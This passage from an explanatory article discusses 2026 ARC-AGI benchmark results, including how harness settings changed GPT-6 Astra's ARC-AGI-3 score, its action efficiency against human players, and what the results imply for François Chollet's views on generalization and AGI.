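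Smaller systems have improved too. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won this year's contest, where entries run offline, with 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%.

The scores on the games depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes that it chose to write, and 99.9% with a harness that kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had found in July that these two settings tripled an older model's score, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The settings contain no knowledge of the games, but they are structure that people designed.

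### What the scores mean for Chollet

The long flat stretch before o3 fits Chollet's view that training ever larger models on text would not be enough. He repeated this view in 2025, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, whose abstract begins, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". The gap between the columns also supports him. Inkling 2 Small solves nearly all the original puzzles and almost none of the games, so a high score on one test of learning is a poor predictor of the score on the next. Part of that gap may come from the harness.

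The results are harder to reconcile with the view that machines need a hand-built stock of core knowledge. Large neural networks passed all three tests after general training and with time to reason. On the games, Astra also did well on efficiency, the standard Chollet cares about most. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison excludes people who failed a level, so if anything it favors the humans. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

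In February, Chollet predicted that models would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, or sooner if the big laboratories targeted it, according to a Hacker News commenter who quoted his post. It took about six months from the launch. Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's post on Astra before publication. The organisation called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not call Astra an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It reasoned that the games, unlike the real world, are small and have fixed rules and definite goals. Mike Knoop, the other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

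ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, which is one reply to the charge that this moves the goalposts. Chollet's definition gives a better one, because it also counts everything relevant that a system learned beforehand, while the count of actions covers only what Astra experienced inside each game. Astra's training may have included many similar games, and The Decoder had already complained that laboratories were tuning their systems to the original puzzles. People also bring years of experience to the games, and nobody has measured how much prior experience either they or Astra had. Until someone does, the scores show that these models can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but not how much earlier practice that required.
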